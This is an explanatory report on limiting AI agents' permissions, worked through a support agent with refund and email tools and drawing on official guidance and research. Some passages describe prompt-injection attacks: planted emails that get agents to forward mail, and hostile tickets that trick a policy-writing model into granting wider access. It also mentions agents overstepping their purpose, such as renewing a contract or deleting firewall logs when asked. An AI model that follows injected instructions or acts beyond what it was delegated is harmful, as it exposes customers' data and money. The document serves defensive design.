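Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers refunds too. It extends Willison's idea and borrows its name from a policy for the Chromium browser. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

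- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check. The support agent has all three even without the email tool, because it reads tickets and can move money in the payment service, which is a sensitive system.

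| Properties kept | How the shop could do it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The agent reads tickets and records and drafts replies and refunds. Staff complete them. | Staff approve a false refund or a misleading reply out of habit. |
| A and C | The agent reads tickets and answers general questions, with no records or payments. | An attacker gets it to send wrong advice or spam from the shop's address. |
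| B and C | The agent acts only on requests from staff and never reads tickets. | It makes mistakes or goes further than staff wanted, and staff still have to read every ticket. |

The middle row is harder to achieve than it looks. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post of the same title, asks how a developer can separate spam from private email when both arrive in the same inbox. Tickets have the same problem because they contain customers' addresses and complaints as well as attackers' instructions. An agent that reads two tickets in one session could reveal one customer's details to the other. Starting a new session for each ticket would prevent this.

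The shop could also have one session read the ticket and a fresh one issue the refund, provided the first passes the second only a category from a fixed list.

Meta says the rule doesn't address agents' own mistakes, spam, excessive privileges or false statements in an answer, and that a user may still confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't account for the number or size of an agent's actions, so an agent that can issue one $5 refund has the same properties under the rule as one that can issue 500 refunds of $200.

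### Restricting agents to low-risk tasks

Six national cyber agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

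The agencies give several reasons. Agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, and every tool or data source gives attackers another way in. The components of an agent system depend on each other, so one compromised component can affect the rest. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, and long chains of decisions make it hard to work out what went wrong. Security tools, standards and tests for agents are immature. Until they improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

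In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to handle customer support tickets. It gives a third-party scheduling component broad access to the agent's system and never reviews those privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures on how often such attacks happen, so their advice is a judgement about uncertainty.

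The agencies don't define "low-risk" precisely. The shop's agent would hardly qualify at present, since it has access to 40,000 customer records and a refund tool. An agent that sorted tickets or answered questions about opening hours probably would. The advice leaves room for riskier uses later, since the same document recommends expanding access gradually and describes approvals for high-stakes actions. It also suggests that an organisation might drop a low-value process instead of automating it.

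### Delay, lost use and less governed tools

If the agent used its full allowance of 500 refunds an hour and each approval decision took 33.2 seconds, supervisors would spend 4.6 hours reviewing each hour's refunds. They would also refuse some legitimate requests. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, about one in seven.

Interruptions matter even more to people who want an agent to work by itself for hours. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default, and that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive already, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

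Strict controls can also push users towards less governed tools, as OpenAI warns. The sessions that begin with permission checks turned off are some evidence of this, and Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing checks out of permission fatigue. These users stayed within one product, where their employer could see the setting. But if the shop banned its agent from reading orders, an employee with a long queue might paste tickets and customer records into a personal chatbot, where the shop would have no limits or logs. It is unclear how often bans lead to this, but the agencies' advice works much better if staff still have an approved tool that helps them.

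How much a restriction inconveniences the shop depends on which power it limits. Very few customers would notice if the agent could no longer email strangers or open other people's accounts, so there is little reason to allow either, with or without approval. But the agent is useful mostly because it can issue refunds. The shop could let it issue small ones alone and send those above $100 to a supervisor, who would then have few enough to read each one properly. The small refunds would still need a limit on their daily total, because the $100 threshold doesn't limit how many the agent can issue.

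## Whether a task's permissions can be stated in advance

Somebody had to choose the $100 refund threshold that limits the support agent, and every other control depends on a similar choice. An authorization server can't limit a token to the right order unless that order is specified, and an approver needs to know what the agent was supposed to be doing. If nobody can write down what a task needs before the agent starts, these controls will either block ordinary work or permit most of what an attacker wants.

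### Wrongful refusals and excess grants

If N is the set of actions a task needs and P is the set a policy permits, the wrongful refusals are the actions in N but not in P (needed but blocked), and the excess grants are the actions in P but not in N (permitted but not needed).

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. People notice refusals before they notice excess permissions, so an organization that adjusts its rules only when people complain will keep loosening them.

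Suppose a supervisor passes ticket 20418 to the agent and writes, "Sort out this customer's complaint." The ticket system links the ticket to order 7311, a $60 lamp. The shop could reasonably turn the supervisor's request into either of these permission sets.

| | Refund the order | Look into the history |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read | The ticket and order 7311 | The ticket and all of this customer's orders and earlier tickets |
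| The agent may do | Refund up to $60 to the card that paid | Send one replacement lamp to the address on the order |
| The agent may write to | The address on the customer's account | The same address |
| Wrongful refusals | The customer wants a new lamp, or a second order also arrived broken | The lamp is out of stock, or the customer wants the money back |
| Excess grants | Power to pay out money when a replacement would do | Years of purchases that have nothing to do with the lamp |

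With the first set of permissions, the agent can't see that the same customer has reported three broken lamps this month, so it may pay a claim that a person would have questioned. With the second, it can see those reports but can't give a refund to an honest customer who wants one. Neither set contains the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to use. Combining them would reduce wrongful refusals but give an attacker both powers.

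### When there is no single smallest grant

The same problem occurs in the permission systems of large companies. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorize each operation in their services. Xu built tasks by grouping related operations, then computed every minimal grant for each task. A grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorizes only part of what it authorizes.

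In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal grants, depending on the type of authorization, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. For example, one Google task was to read information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. One permission sufficient for this task allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, while another allows 565, 61 of which change something. Which permission counts as smaller depends on whether the person granting it worries more about how much the agent can reach or how much it can change.

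These percentages describe the tables, so a working agent might face such choices more or less often. The tables also leave out limits on particular resources, such as a single order. Xu points out that adding finer limits can only create more grants that nobody can rank.

Language models are good at finding a minimal grant but less good at choosing among several minimal grants. Xu offered six models a mixture of minimal and larger grants and asked for the one with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, though, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services reached, and access to administrative functions. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the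 grant. The shop's supervisor would then see both columns of the table above and decide which risk she prefers.

### Four possible sources

| Source | What it knows | What it lacks | Who bears its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The result they want | Which permissions produce it, and what an unread document will require | The user, and anyone whose data the agent can reach |
| An administrator | Roles, legal duties and dangerous combinations | The particular task | Staff and customers when the policy refuses; the organisation and its customers after misuse |
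| The tool's developer | What the code does | Who will use the tool, and for what | Mostly the organisations that install it |
| A model that reads the request | The request and the tools' documentation | Unstated preferences, and any text withheld for safety | The organisation that relies on it |

### Users and administrators

A user knows the goal best, so one option is to predict what the user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 205 people judged short hypothetical scenarios about agents accessing and sharing data, and uses their answers to design a model that predicts permission decisions. The conference's reviewers describe the model as preliminary. Even perfect predictions would show only what people would allow. That may be more than the task needs, since people who supervise agents often approve actions they never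 asked for.

Administrators can set limits that no user's request may exceed. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may request something the operator's policy prohibits, and that an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. The operator's policy and the user's access rights therefore have to apply together. Administrators can also see how permissions combine across the organisation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

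However, a single fixed policy for every task can block actions the agent needs or allow harmful ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gave an agent 20 file and email tasks and ran each five times. The agent completed none of them under a policy that blocked every change, because each task required one. It completed 12.2 tasks on average when the policy blocked only deletion, but that policy didn't stop it from forwarding company emails on the instructions in a planted message.

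Writing a separate policy for every agent, tool and user would be more precise, but *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) considers this impractical as deployments grow. It suggests deriving policies from observed use instead. The shop's logs would show that most tickets require one customer's record. But they would also include any past misuse, and they might not include a product recall, which happens once every few years.

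### The tool's developer

A tool server has fixed code, so the permissions it needs should be easier to state in advance than an agent's. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each MCP server come with a manifest, a list of general capabilities such as reading files or making network connections. A container isolates the server from the rest of the computer and blocks any access the manifest doesn't list. The design borrows from Android's permission system.

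Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. GPT-5-mini wrote five drafts for each server and GPT-5 merged them. The researchers then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. About 74% of the developers didn't reply, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The published accuracy of 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the other 75 manifests are.

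Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. Many of these entries were easy, since hardly any server needs a camera or a microphone. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 differences, Bühler and colleagues count 23 as missing capabilities, which would cause wrongful refusals, and six as excess grants. But their published precision (0.94) and recall (0.96) suggest more excess grants than missing capabilities, so it is unclear which error was more common.

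A correct manifest can still permit serious harm. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files, and a server with both permissions can send files to a stranger. AgentBound therefore asks the user to approve specific directories and web addresses when the server runs. It blocked attacks that exceeded a server's permissions, but not one that redirected a cryptocurrency payment through a permitted service. The shop's email tool could have an accurate manifest and still send customer records to any address.

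Developers also have a reason to request too many permissions, because a missing one makes their product fail, while an extra one mostly puts other people at risk. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, although its interface offered only reading.

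### A model that reads the request

MiniScope tries to replace guesswork with calculation. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to call, and ordinary software looks up which OAuth scopes allow each one. If c(s) is the number of operations that scope s allows, and x(s) is 1 when the user grants that scope and 0 otherwise, the software finds the smallest value of

Σ c(s) · x(s)

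for which every planned operation has at least one granted scope that allows it. The user then approves or rejects the result.

Zhu and colleagues compared this method with language models that received the same plans and chose the scopes themselves. The requests were synthetic but involved ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Proprietary models matched the calculated answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors were excess grants, since they seldom granted too little except on some Outlook tasks. In tasks that spanned several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations as the calculated minimum, and those chosen by the open model Qwen3-30B allowed 2.19 times as many.

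The calculated answer isn't always the only reasonable one, because the calculation counts operations regardless of whether they read or change anything. In Xu's BigQuery example, a model that chose the read-only permission would be marked as granting too much.

The input to these models also included the operations the agent planned to use, which makes their task easier than writing permissions from a request alone. The same is true of the model in Yan's study, which reviewed 18 proposed actions one at a time. It referred to a person all seven actions that went beyond the user's task and three of the 11 that didn't.

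Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has the harder job of writing rules before the agent has proposed any action. (The reviewing model in Gemini CLI has the same name.) A language model reads the request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, then writes a rule for each tool and a reason for it. Ordinary code enforces the rules. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy. In all but one task, Conseca also blocked the planted message's instruction to forward emails. The exception was a task in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

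Conseca therefore stopped an attack that the permissive fixed policy allowed, and it reduced the number of completed tasks by about the same amount. Some tasks failed because Conseca refused a step that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way. The test used twenty handwritten tasks and a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is too little to estimate how often this would happen at a real company.

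One of the published policies is both too strict and too permissive. The user, Alice, asked the agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. Conseca let the agent email any address at her company as long as the subject line contained the word "urgent". This rule would block a reply to a message titled "Server down" and permit an email to a colleague who had never written to her.

PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), authorizes the operations that a request implies, with specific values such as the amount and the recipient. For a request to refund $60 on order 7311, the result would be much like the single-refund token described earlier, but derived from the wording of the request.

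One objection is that natural language is too ambiguous to produce precise permissions. *Beyond OAuth* responds with analogies, such as an escrow company that handles a transaction without being fully trusted. But an escrow company works from terms that the parties have already agreed, whereas a request like "Sort out this customer's complaint" doesn't specify whether the customer should get money, or how much. PAuth seems promising for requests that specify what the user wants, but those are also the requests that people could most easily turn into permissions themselves.

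### Keeping outside text away from the policy

Suppose the shop lets a model read each ticket and decide which permissions the agent needs to handle it. An attacker writes that the complaint concerns 12 orders on relatives' accounts and that the agent will need to see all of them. If the model relies on this claim, it writes a policy that allows access to those accounts. Strictly enforcing the policy then gives no protection, because it already allows the access the attacker wanted.

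Conseca's policy writer therefore sees only the request and whatever context the developer chose to trust. In the prototype, that context included email addresses and the names of files and folders. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address can itself contain instructions, so developers have to judge which fields an attacker could use. File names carry the same risk if the agent saves attachments under names the sender chose. The shop would have to leave out customers' names and delivery notes, because customers can type anything in those fields.

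This protection makes the policy less accurate, as Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge, because the policy writer can't predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read. In the shop, it might have the customer's orders but not the ticket, which could be about a broken lamp, a late parcel or a duplicate charge. It has to either allow the actions for every case, which creates excess grants, or wrongly refuse some of them.

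MiniScope allows the agent to revise its plan after reading outside text and relies on the user to notice if something is wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an event, and the email says to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail. The user can refuse, but in the example refusing ends the task before the agent sends the legitimate reply.

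AgentBound has a similar weakness when its models write the manifest for a malicious server, because the models read code and documentation written by the server's author. The tests on malicious servers didn't measure this weakness, because Bühler and colleagues used manifests that they had written by hand or generated from the original, harmless versions of the servers.

### Combining several sources

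Each source provides different information, so it makes sense to combine them. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes an upper limit based on the agent's role, a classifier that reads the task's context, and a list of prohibited combinations. The agent receives only the permissions that all three allow.

This reduces excess grants but can add wrongful refusals. If three sources each left out a needed permission in 5% of tasks, and their errors were independent, the combination would block

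1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of tasks. The shop can avoid most of this by using the role limit and the prohibited combinations only for things it would never want, such as reading 40,000 records for one ticket. Most of the remaining refusals would then come from the classifier, which has to predict what the particular ticket needs.

### Software repositories

Coding agents are probably the hardest case. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of AI-assisted coding and concludes that most defences rely on a model's judgement and address isolated threats. It lists enforceable limits on agents' authority as an open research challenge.

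Their account of how coding agents work suggests why designs that separate planning from reading are hard to use in repositories. Many agents follow instructions from repository files throughout the session. Error messages and test results also enter the model's context and help determine the next step. A plan written before the agent reads any of this can't account for a failing test that requires a new software package. Runtime checks face a related difficulty, because a check that detects the installation command still has to determine whether the package is part of fixing the bug or was suggested by a planted comment.

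*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which sets an upper limit on authority for a coding task, based on a prediction made before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can receive authority only from within that limit. The agent may be unable to finish the task if the prediction leaves out package installation, but an attacker can exploit the permission if it allows installation from any source. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change. This reduces wrongful refusals, but someone has to judge each expansion while the agent is working.

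### An experiment that would settle the question

Current studies don't test whether anyone can predict the permissions that real requests need. The requests in MiniScope and Conseca were invented, and Xu generated tasks from permission tables. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests task-specific permissions, but its researchers supplied the list of permitted actions and resources for each task. This can show whether a correct list limits the damage, but not whether anyone could have written it in advance.

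A better experiment would use several thousand past tickets, with extra examples of rare complaints. Supervisors, administrators, tool developers and a language model would each write permissions without seeing the text of the ticket. Experienced staff would then read the ticket and record every set of actions they would accept as proper handling. A policy would count as wrongly refusing a ticket only if it permitted none of those sets.

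The agent would handle each ticket twice under each policy in a copy of the shop's systems, first as originally written and then with text added by attackers who know the rules. The researchers would measure how many genuine tickets each policy blocks, how much staff time it takes, and how much money and data it would expose if an attack worked. The sample has to be large, because a policy that wrongly refuses 1% of genuine tickets would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none in a sample of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%).

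The most important comparison is between permissions written for each ticket and a fixed limit of one customer's records, one capped refund and one reply address per ticket. If the permissions written for each ticket exposed much less money and data than the fixed limit, and blocked few additional tickets, that would be good evidence that predicting each ticket's needs is worthwhile. If the fixed limit did about as well, the shop could stop predicting them. Coding agents would need a separate experiment with real bug reports, because no comparably simple limit fits most of their tasks.

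## What a permission policy for agents should contain

Until someone runs that experiment, the shop can use fixed limits for each ticket of one customer's records, one capped refund and one reply address. It can document these in a permission record, a short document that lists one agent's limits, who approved them, where software enforces them, and what an attacker could still do within them. A permission policy requires a record for every agent and denies access to any agent without one.

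### A record for the support agent

| Item | Entry for the support agent | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | The head of customer support. The agent answers questions about orders and refunds faulty items. | Somebody has to approve changes, and staff need a standard for judging actions that break no limit. |
| Identity | Its own account, which no person or other program uses | Staff can trace this agent's actions and cut it off without stopping anything else. |
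| Tools and operations | Read a record, create a refund, send an email. No exports, deletions or shell. | A tool's name doesn't show which operations it allows. |
| Data | The record and orders of the customer whose ticket is open | This limits how much can leak. |
| Destinations | Email to that customer's verified address, and refunds to the card that paid | Stolen data or money is worth little if it can't reach the attacker. |
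| Amount and rate | One refund per ticket, up to $50. No more than $1,000 a day and 20 tickets an hour across all copies of the agent. | Small permitted actions add up. |
| Second decision | A supervisor releases refunds above $50, up to $200, and any refund after the day's $1,000 | Staff review the refunds that could cost most. |
| Retained authority | A separate entry for each kind of compromise | The owner can judge whether the possible loss is acceptable. |
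| Expiry | Tokens last five minutes. The whole grant lasts 90 days. | Access should end unless someone renews it. |
| New review | After an incident, or a change of tool, data source, model, harness or owner | Each of these can change what the agent can do. |
| Revocation | Pause the queue, stop running tasks, disable the account, revoke its tokens and keys, check for pending refunds | People under pressure forget steps. |
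| Logs and drills | Ticket, action, amount, recipient, result and approver for each call. A drill every three months. | The shop's reaction time is a guess until staff have practised. |

The shop has lowered the approval threshold from $100 to $50, so a supervisor now has to release the refund for the $60 lamp.

The agent's stated purpose covers cases that the other limits miss. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which isn't part of processing invoices. The support agent could email a customer a promise of free repairs for life. No cap would stop that email, but staff who found it could tell from the stated purpose that the agent had gone beyond its job.

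In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise warn against letting agents use people's credentials or running agents under a local user's account.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could classify its own $200 refund as routine. The agencies also describe an agent that installs software updates and has write access to every file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and delete the firewall logs, and it does both. The shop should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't change them.

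OpenAI suggests running drills that involve a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It also advises companies to write down in advance what has to happen before a stopped agent can resume work. This seems wise, because the owner will be under pressure to restart the agent while customers are waiting.

### How much the limits reduce the loss

With its original permissions, the support agent could pay out $300,000 and disclose 40,000 records in the three hours the shop needs to notice an attack and revoke access. Under the new record, it can handle at most

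20 × 3 = 60

tickets in that time, so it can read at most 60 customers' records, or 0.15% of the total. One $50 refund per ticket would cost the shop 60 × $50 = $3,000, but the daily cap stops the agent at $1,000.

The agent could reach the $1,000 daily refund cap with 20 refunds in the first hour. If the shop reacted within one hour instead of three, it would reduce the exposed records from 60 to 20 but still lose $1,000. An attack that continued past midnight could use two days' allowances and cost the shop $2,000.

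The 20 tickets an hour must be an enforced limit. If it were only the usual volume, an attacker could send 5,000 tickets in different customers' names, and each would permit the agent to open another record. Under the limit, the extra tickets wait or go to staff. An attacker can still delay replies to honest customers by sending many tickets.

The $1,000 also leaves out any false refunds that the supervisor approves. If a manipulated agent requested $200 on all 60 tickets and she approved everything, the shop would lose $12,000. If she made mistakes as often as the volunteers who used the best approval screen, who accepted 24.2% of unsafe requests, it would lose about

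60 × 0.242 × $200 ≈ $2,900.

The limits also create work for a supervisor, who has to release every refund beyond the daily allowance. The allowance covers only 20 refunds of $50. On a day with 100 more refunds, releasing them at about 33 seconds each would take her 55 minutes. If that is too long, the shop could raise the cap and see from the record how much more it could lose as a result.

### Where each limit has to be enforced

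OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The table applies this advice to the shop and shows whether each limit still holds when the model is misled, a tool server is malicious, the harness is hijacked or a credential is stolen.

| Limit | What enforces it | Which compromises it survives | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's record per ticket | The database, which accepts only tokens issued for an open ticket | All four | A malicious tool server or hijacked harness can copy each record it handles. |
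| $50 a refund and $1,000 a day | The payment service, through caps on the agent's key | All four | The agent can pay false refunds below the caps. |
| 20 tickets an hour | The ticket system, together with the server that issues tokens | All four | An attacker can fill the queue. |
| Email only to verified addresses | A mail gateway, which looks up the address itself | A misled model or a stolen mail credential | A malicious tool server or hijacked harness can send data over its own network connection. |
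| Approval of larger refunds | The payment service, which requires the supervisor's own login | All four | The supervisor can make a mistake. |

The ticket system also has to determine which ticket is open. If the harness could report any ticket as open to the token server, an attacker who controlled the harness could choose whose record to read.

With the limits in these places, the shop could write the following entry for retained authority over three hours:

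- An attacker who misleads the model can make the agent read 60 records, refund $1,000 without approval, and send misleading messages to 60 customers. If the harness starts a new session for each ticket, the agent can't send one customer's data to another.
- A malicious record server can pass 60 customers' records to its operator. A malicious refund server can pay out $1,000, and a malicious email server can copy every message it handles.
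- An attacker who controls the harness can do all of this and can also take whatever else is on the machine, such as copies of old tickets.
- A thief with one ticket's token can read one record or issue one refund of up to $50, for at most five minutes. A thief with the payment key can take $1,000 a day until somebody revokes it.

The maximum loss in this entry depends on which component enforces the daily cap. If the payment company can't set a daily cap for a single key, the refund server has to keep the running total. A misled model or a hijacked harness would still be limited to $1,000 a day, but a malicious refund server, or a thief with the payment key, would face only the original caps and could take $100,000 an hour. A single figure for "maximum loss" would hide this difference.

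### Limits on combined actions

The $1,000 and 60-record figures also hold only if the shop notices the attack. A careful attacker might take slightly less than the daily cap for a month, which could cost almost $30,000. A malicious record server could copy up to 20 × 24 = 480 records a day, so it would need at least 83 days to collect all 40,000. The policy should therefore include a monthly total as well as a daily one, and name someone to check it.

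Limits set separately for each agent can also allow too much in total. If the shop adds a second agent to handle returned parcels and gives it the same refund limits, each agent could refund $50 on the same $60 lamp. The customer would then receive $100 without either agent breaking its rules. Capping the total refunds on an order at the price paid would prevent this, however many agents the shop runs.

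A limit like this is one of seven structural requirements that Surapani and colleagues propose for agent authorization. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be contestable afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. The seven requirements come from established principles such as least privilege and checking every access at the time of use. Their review applies these principles to identity and credentials, delegation, enforcement at each tool call, prompt injection, and audit trails.

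The fourth requirement covers such limits on combined actions. Surapani and colleagues identify these limits and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main gaps in existing mechanisms. They don't claim that the principles are new.

The shop can enforce a limit on total refunds fairly easily because every refund passes through one payment service. Combinations of actions across services are harder to control, since no single service handles both the record look-up and the email that follows. The permission record can at least list the combinations that the owner has prohibited, such as holding two customers' records in one session, but it can't include those that nobody has thought of.

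### What official and professional bodies ask for

The most extensive official advice is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. It sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It recommends roughly a hundred practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies advise restricting agents to low-risk tasks for now and giving each agent its own cryptographic identity in a trusted registry. They also advise operators to regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running and deny access to any that it doesn't list.

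NIST has mostly asked questions so far. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to reduce the impact of a prompt injection after it happens. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, which is close to the aggregation problem. Their project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

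*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk, reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. The NCCoE, a NIST centre, would run the project. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says the centre has released a summary of the comments and will accept further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses instead of "AI".) The centre still has to draft a project description.

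*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), covers public responses to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. They also agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's analysis of the filings, reports that the most frequent concrete requests included enforcement by deterministic software, separate agent identities with scoped credentials, and least privilege across tools and code.

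OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Both OpenAI and the six agencies refer readers to the list, and the agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, in which a team works out how an attacker might misuse a system. The shop could use the list to check whether its entry on retained authority has overlooked a kind of attack, but it would still have to set its own limits.

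The table compares the two sets of recommendations with the questions in NIST's concept paper.

| Item | Six agencies | OpenAI | NIST's concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Assign legal accountability and ownership of the risk | Name an accountable owner for each agent | Asks how to tie an agent to a person |
| Identity | A distinct identity in a registry | A distinct identity | Asks what information an agent's identity needs |
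| Operations and data | Exact resources and operations | An inventory of systems, data and actions | Asks how to set least privilege |
| Destinations | Approval for high-cost network traffic | Limits on where data can go | Interested in tracking data flows |
| Amount and rate | Limits on resource use and request rates | Payment thresholds and limits on repeated actions | No question about this |
| Second decision | Human approval for high-impact actions | An independent check before sensitive actions | Asks how to link approvals to a person |
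| Expiry | Credentials that end with the job | Temporary authority that ends with the task | Asks about issuing, updating and revoking keys |
| New review | Continuous evaluation as access grows | A review after meaningful changes | Asks whether policies can change with the agent's context |
| Incident drills | Regular tests of the response plan | Drills before broad autonomy | No question about this |
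| Retained authority | Threat modelling and containment | An assessment of the effective blast radius | Asks how to limit the impact of an injection |

The agencies and OpenAI agree on most of the record but differ more on logs. The agencies want operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, interactions with memory, and the agent's internal reasoning. OpenAI warns against collecting content indiscriminately and prefers to keep references and decisions but remove private text. OpenAI's approach suits the shop better, because a log with the full text of every ticket and customer record would be a second customer database that the limit of one record per ticket wouldn't cover.

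They also put different weight on approvals. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. But one hostile ticket could mislead all of those agents. NIST compares approval fatigue to a known attack in which someone sends a victim login prompts until the victim accepts one. A daily cap seems a better first safeguard for the shop, since it works even when the supervisor is tired.

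None of these documents calls for a written statement of what an attacker could do in each kind of compromise. OpenAI comes closest by telling security managers to assess each agent's effective blast radius and, before extending the agent's reach, to document credible abuse scenarios and what could influence the agent's decisions. A manager could follow this advice and still write only "high" or "medium". Writing the statement also takes more work than making an inventory, because someone has to find out where each limit applies. The shop would discover through that work that its payment company can't enforce a daily cap.

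### Who answers for the agent's actions

When an employee approves a refund, others can question her about it, and she has professional and legal duties. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the people who build the surrounding system assign that responsibility. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how responsibility can become unclear when several agents handle a payment. Each agent makes part of the decision, their logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice caused an error.

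OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. This rule is hard to dispute for permissions, even though it benefits OpenAI as a company that sells models. The shop chose to give the agent a refund tool, and neither the customer nor the model's developer could have set the refund cap.

According to OpenAI, a provider that runs the whole agent platform is largely responsible for securing the service and keeping its customers' data apart, and it must protect any credentials it stores. The shop still has to decide who can start the agent, what it can reach and which actions need approval.

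A reasonable division would follow what each party controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The text of the ticket | Fraud or a deliberate attack, but not the agent's mistakes with an honest ticket |
| The shop, as deployer | The agent's purpose, permissions and limits | Losses within the limits it accepted, and limits it could have set but didn't |
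| The tool provider | The tool server, its credentials and its updates | Checks that it promised but didn't carry out, and new powers it added without notice |
| The model developer | The model's training and the published test results | Misleading claims about how well the model resists manipulation |

More than one party can be at fault. Suppose the email tool's provider adds a feature for sending files to any web address and announces it in its release notes. An attacker uses the feature to take 60 customer records. The provider added the feature, but the shop let its agent use the new version without reviewing it. OpenAI advises companies to block newly exposed actions until the capability's owner has reviewed them. Following this advice would have prevented the theft.

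The shop should assign responsibility among its staff with the same care. If the head of support sets a threshold that sends a supervisor 500 refunds an hour to review, the head of support bears most of the blame for a missed fraud. The record shows who chose the threshold and when, and the log shows how long the supervisor had for each decision.

### What is voluntary and what is law

The documents compared above are all voluntary for the shop. The agencies describe their guidance as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. NIST's concept paper is a request for comments, and OpenAI's guide is advice from a supplier. The technical token standards bind the shop only if it adopts them or a contract requires them. Contracts may be the quickest way to make parts of the record enforceable. For example, the shop could require its tool providers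 to announce new operations 30 days ahead or to honour a revocation within five minutes.

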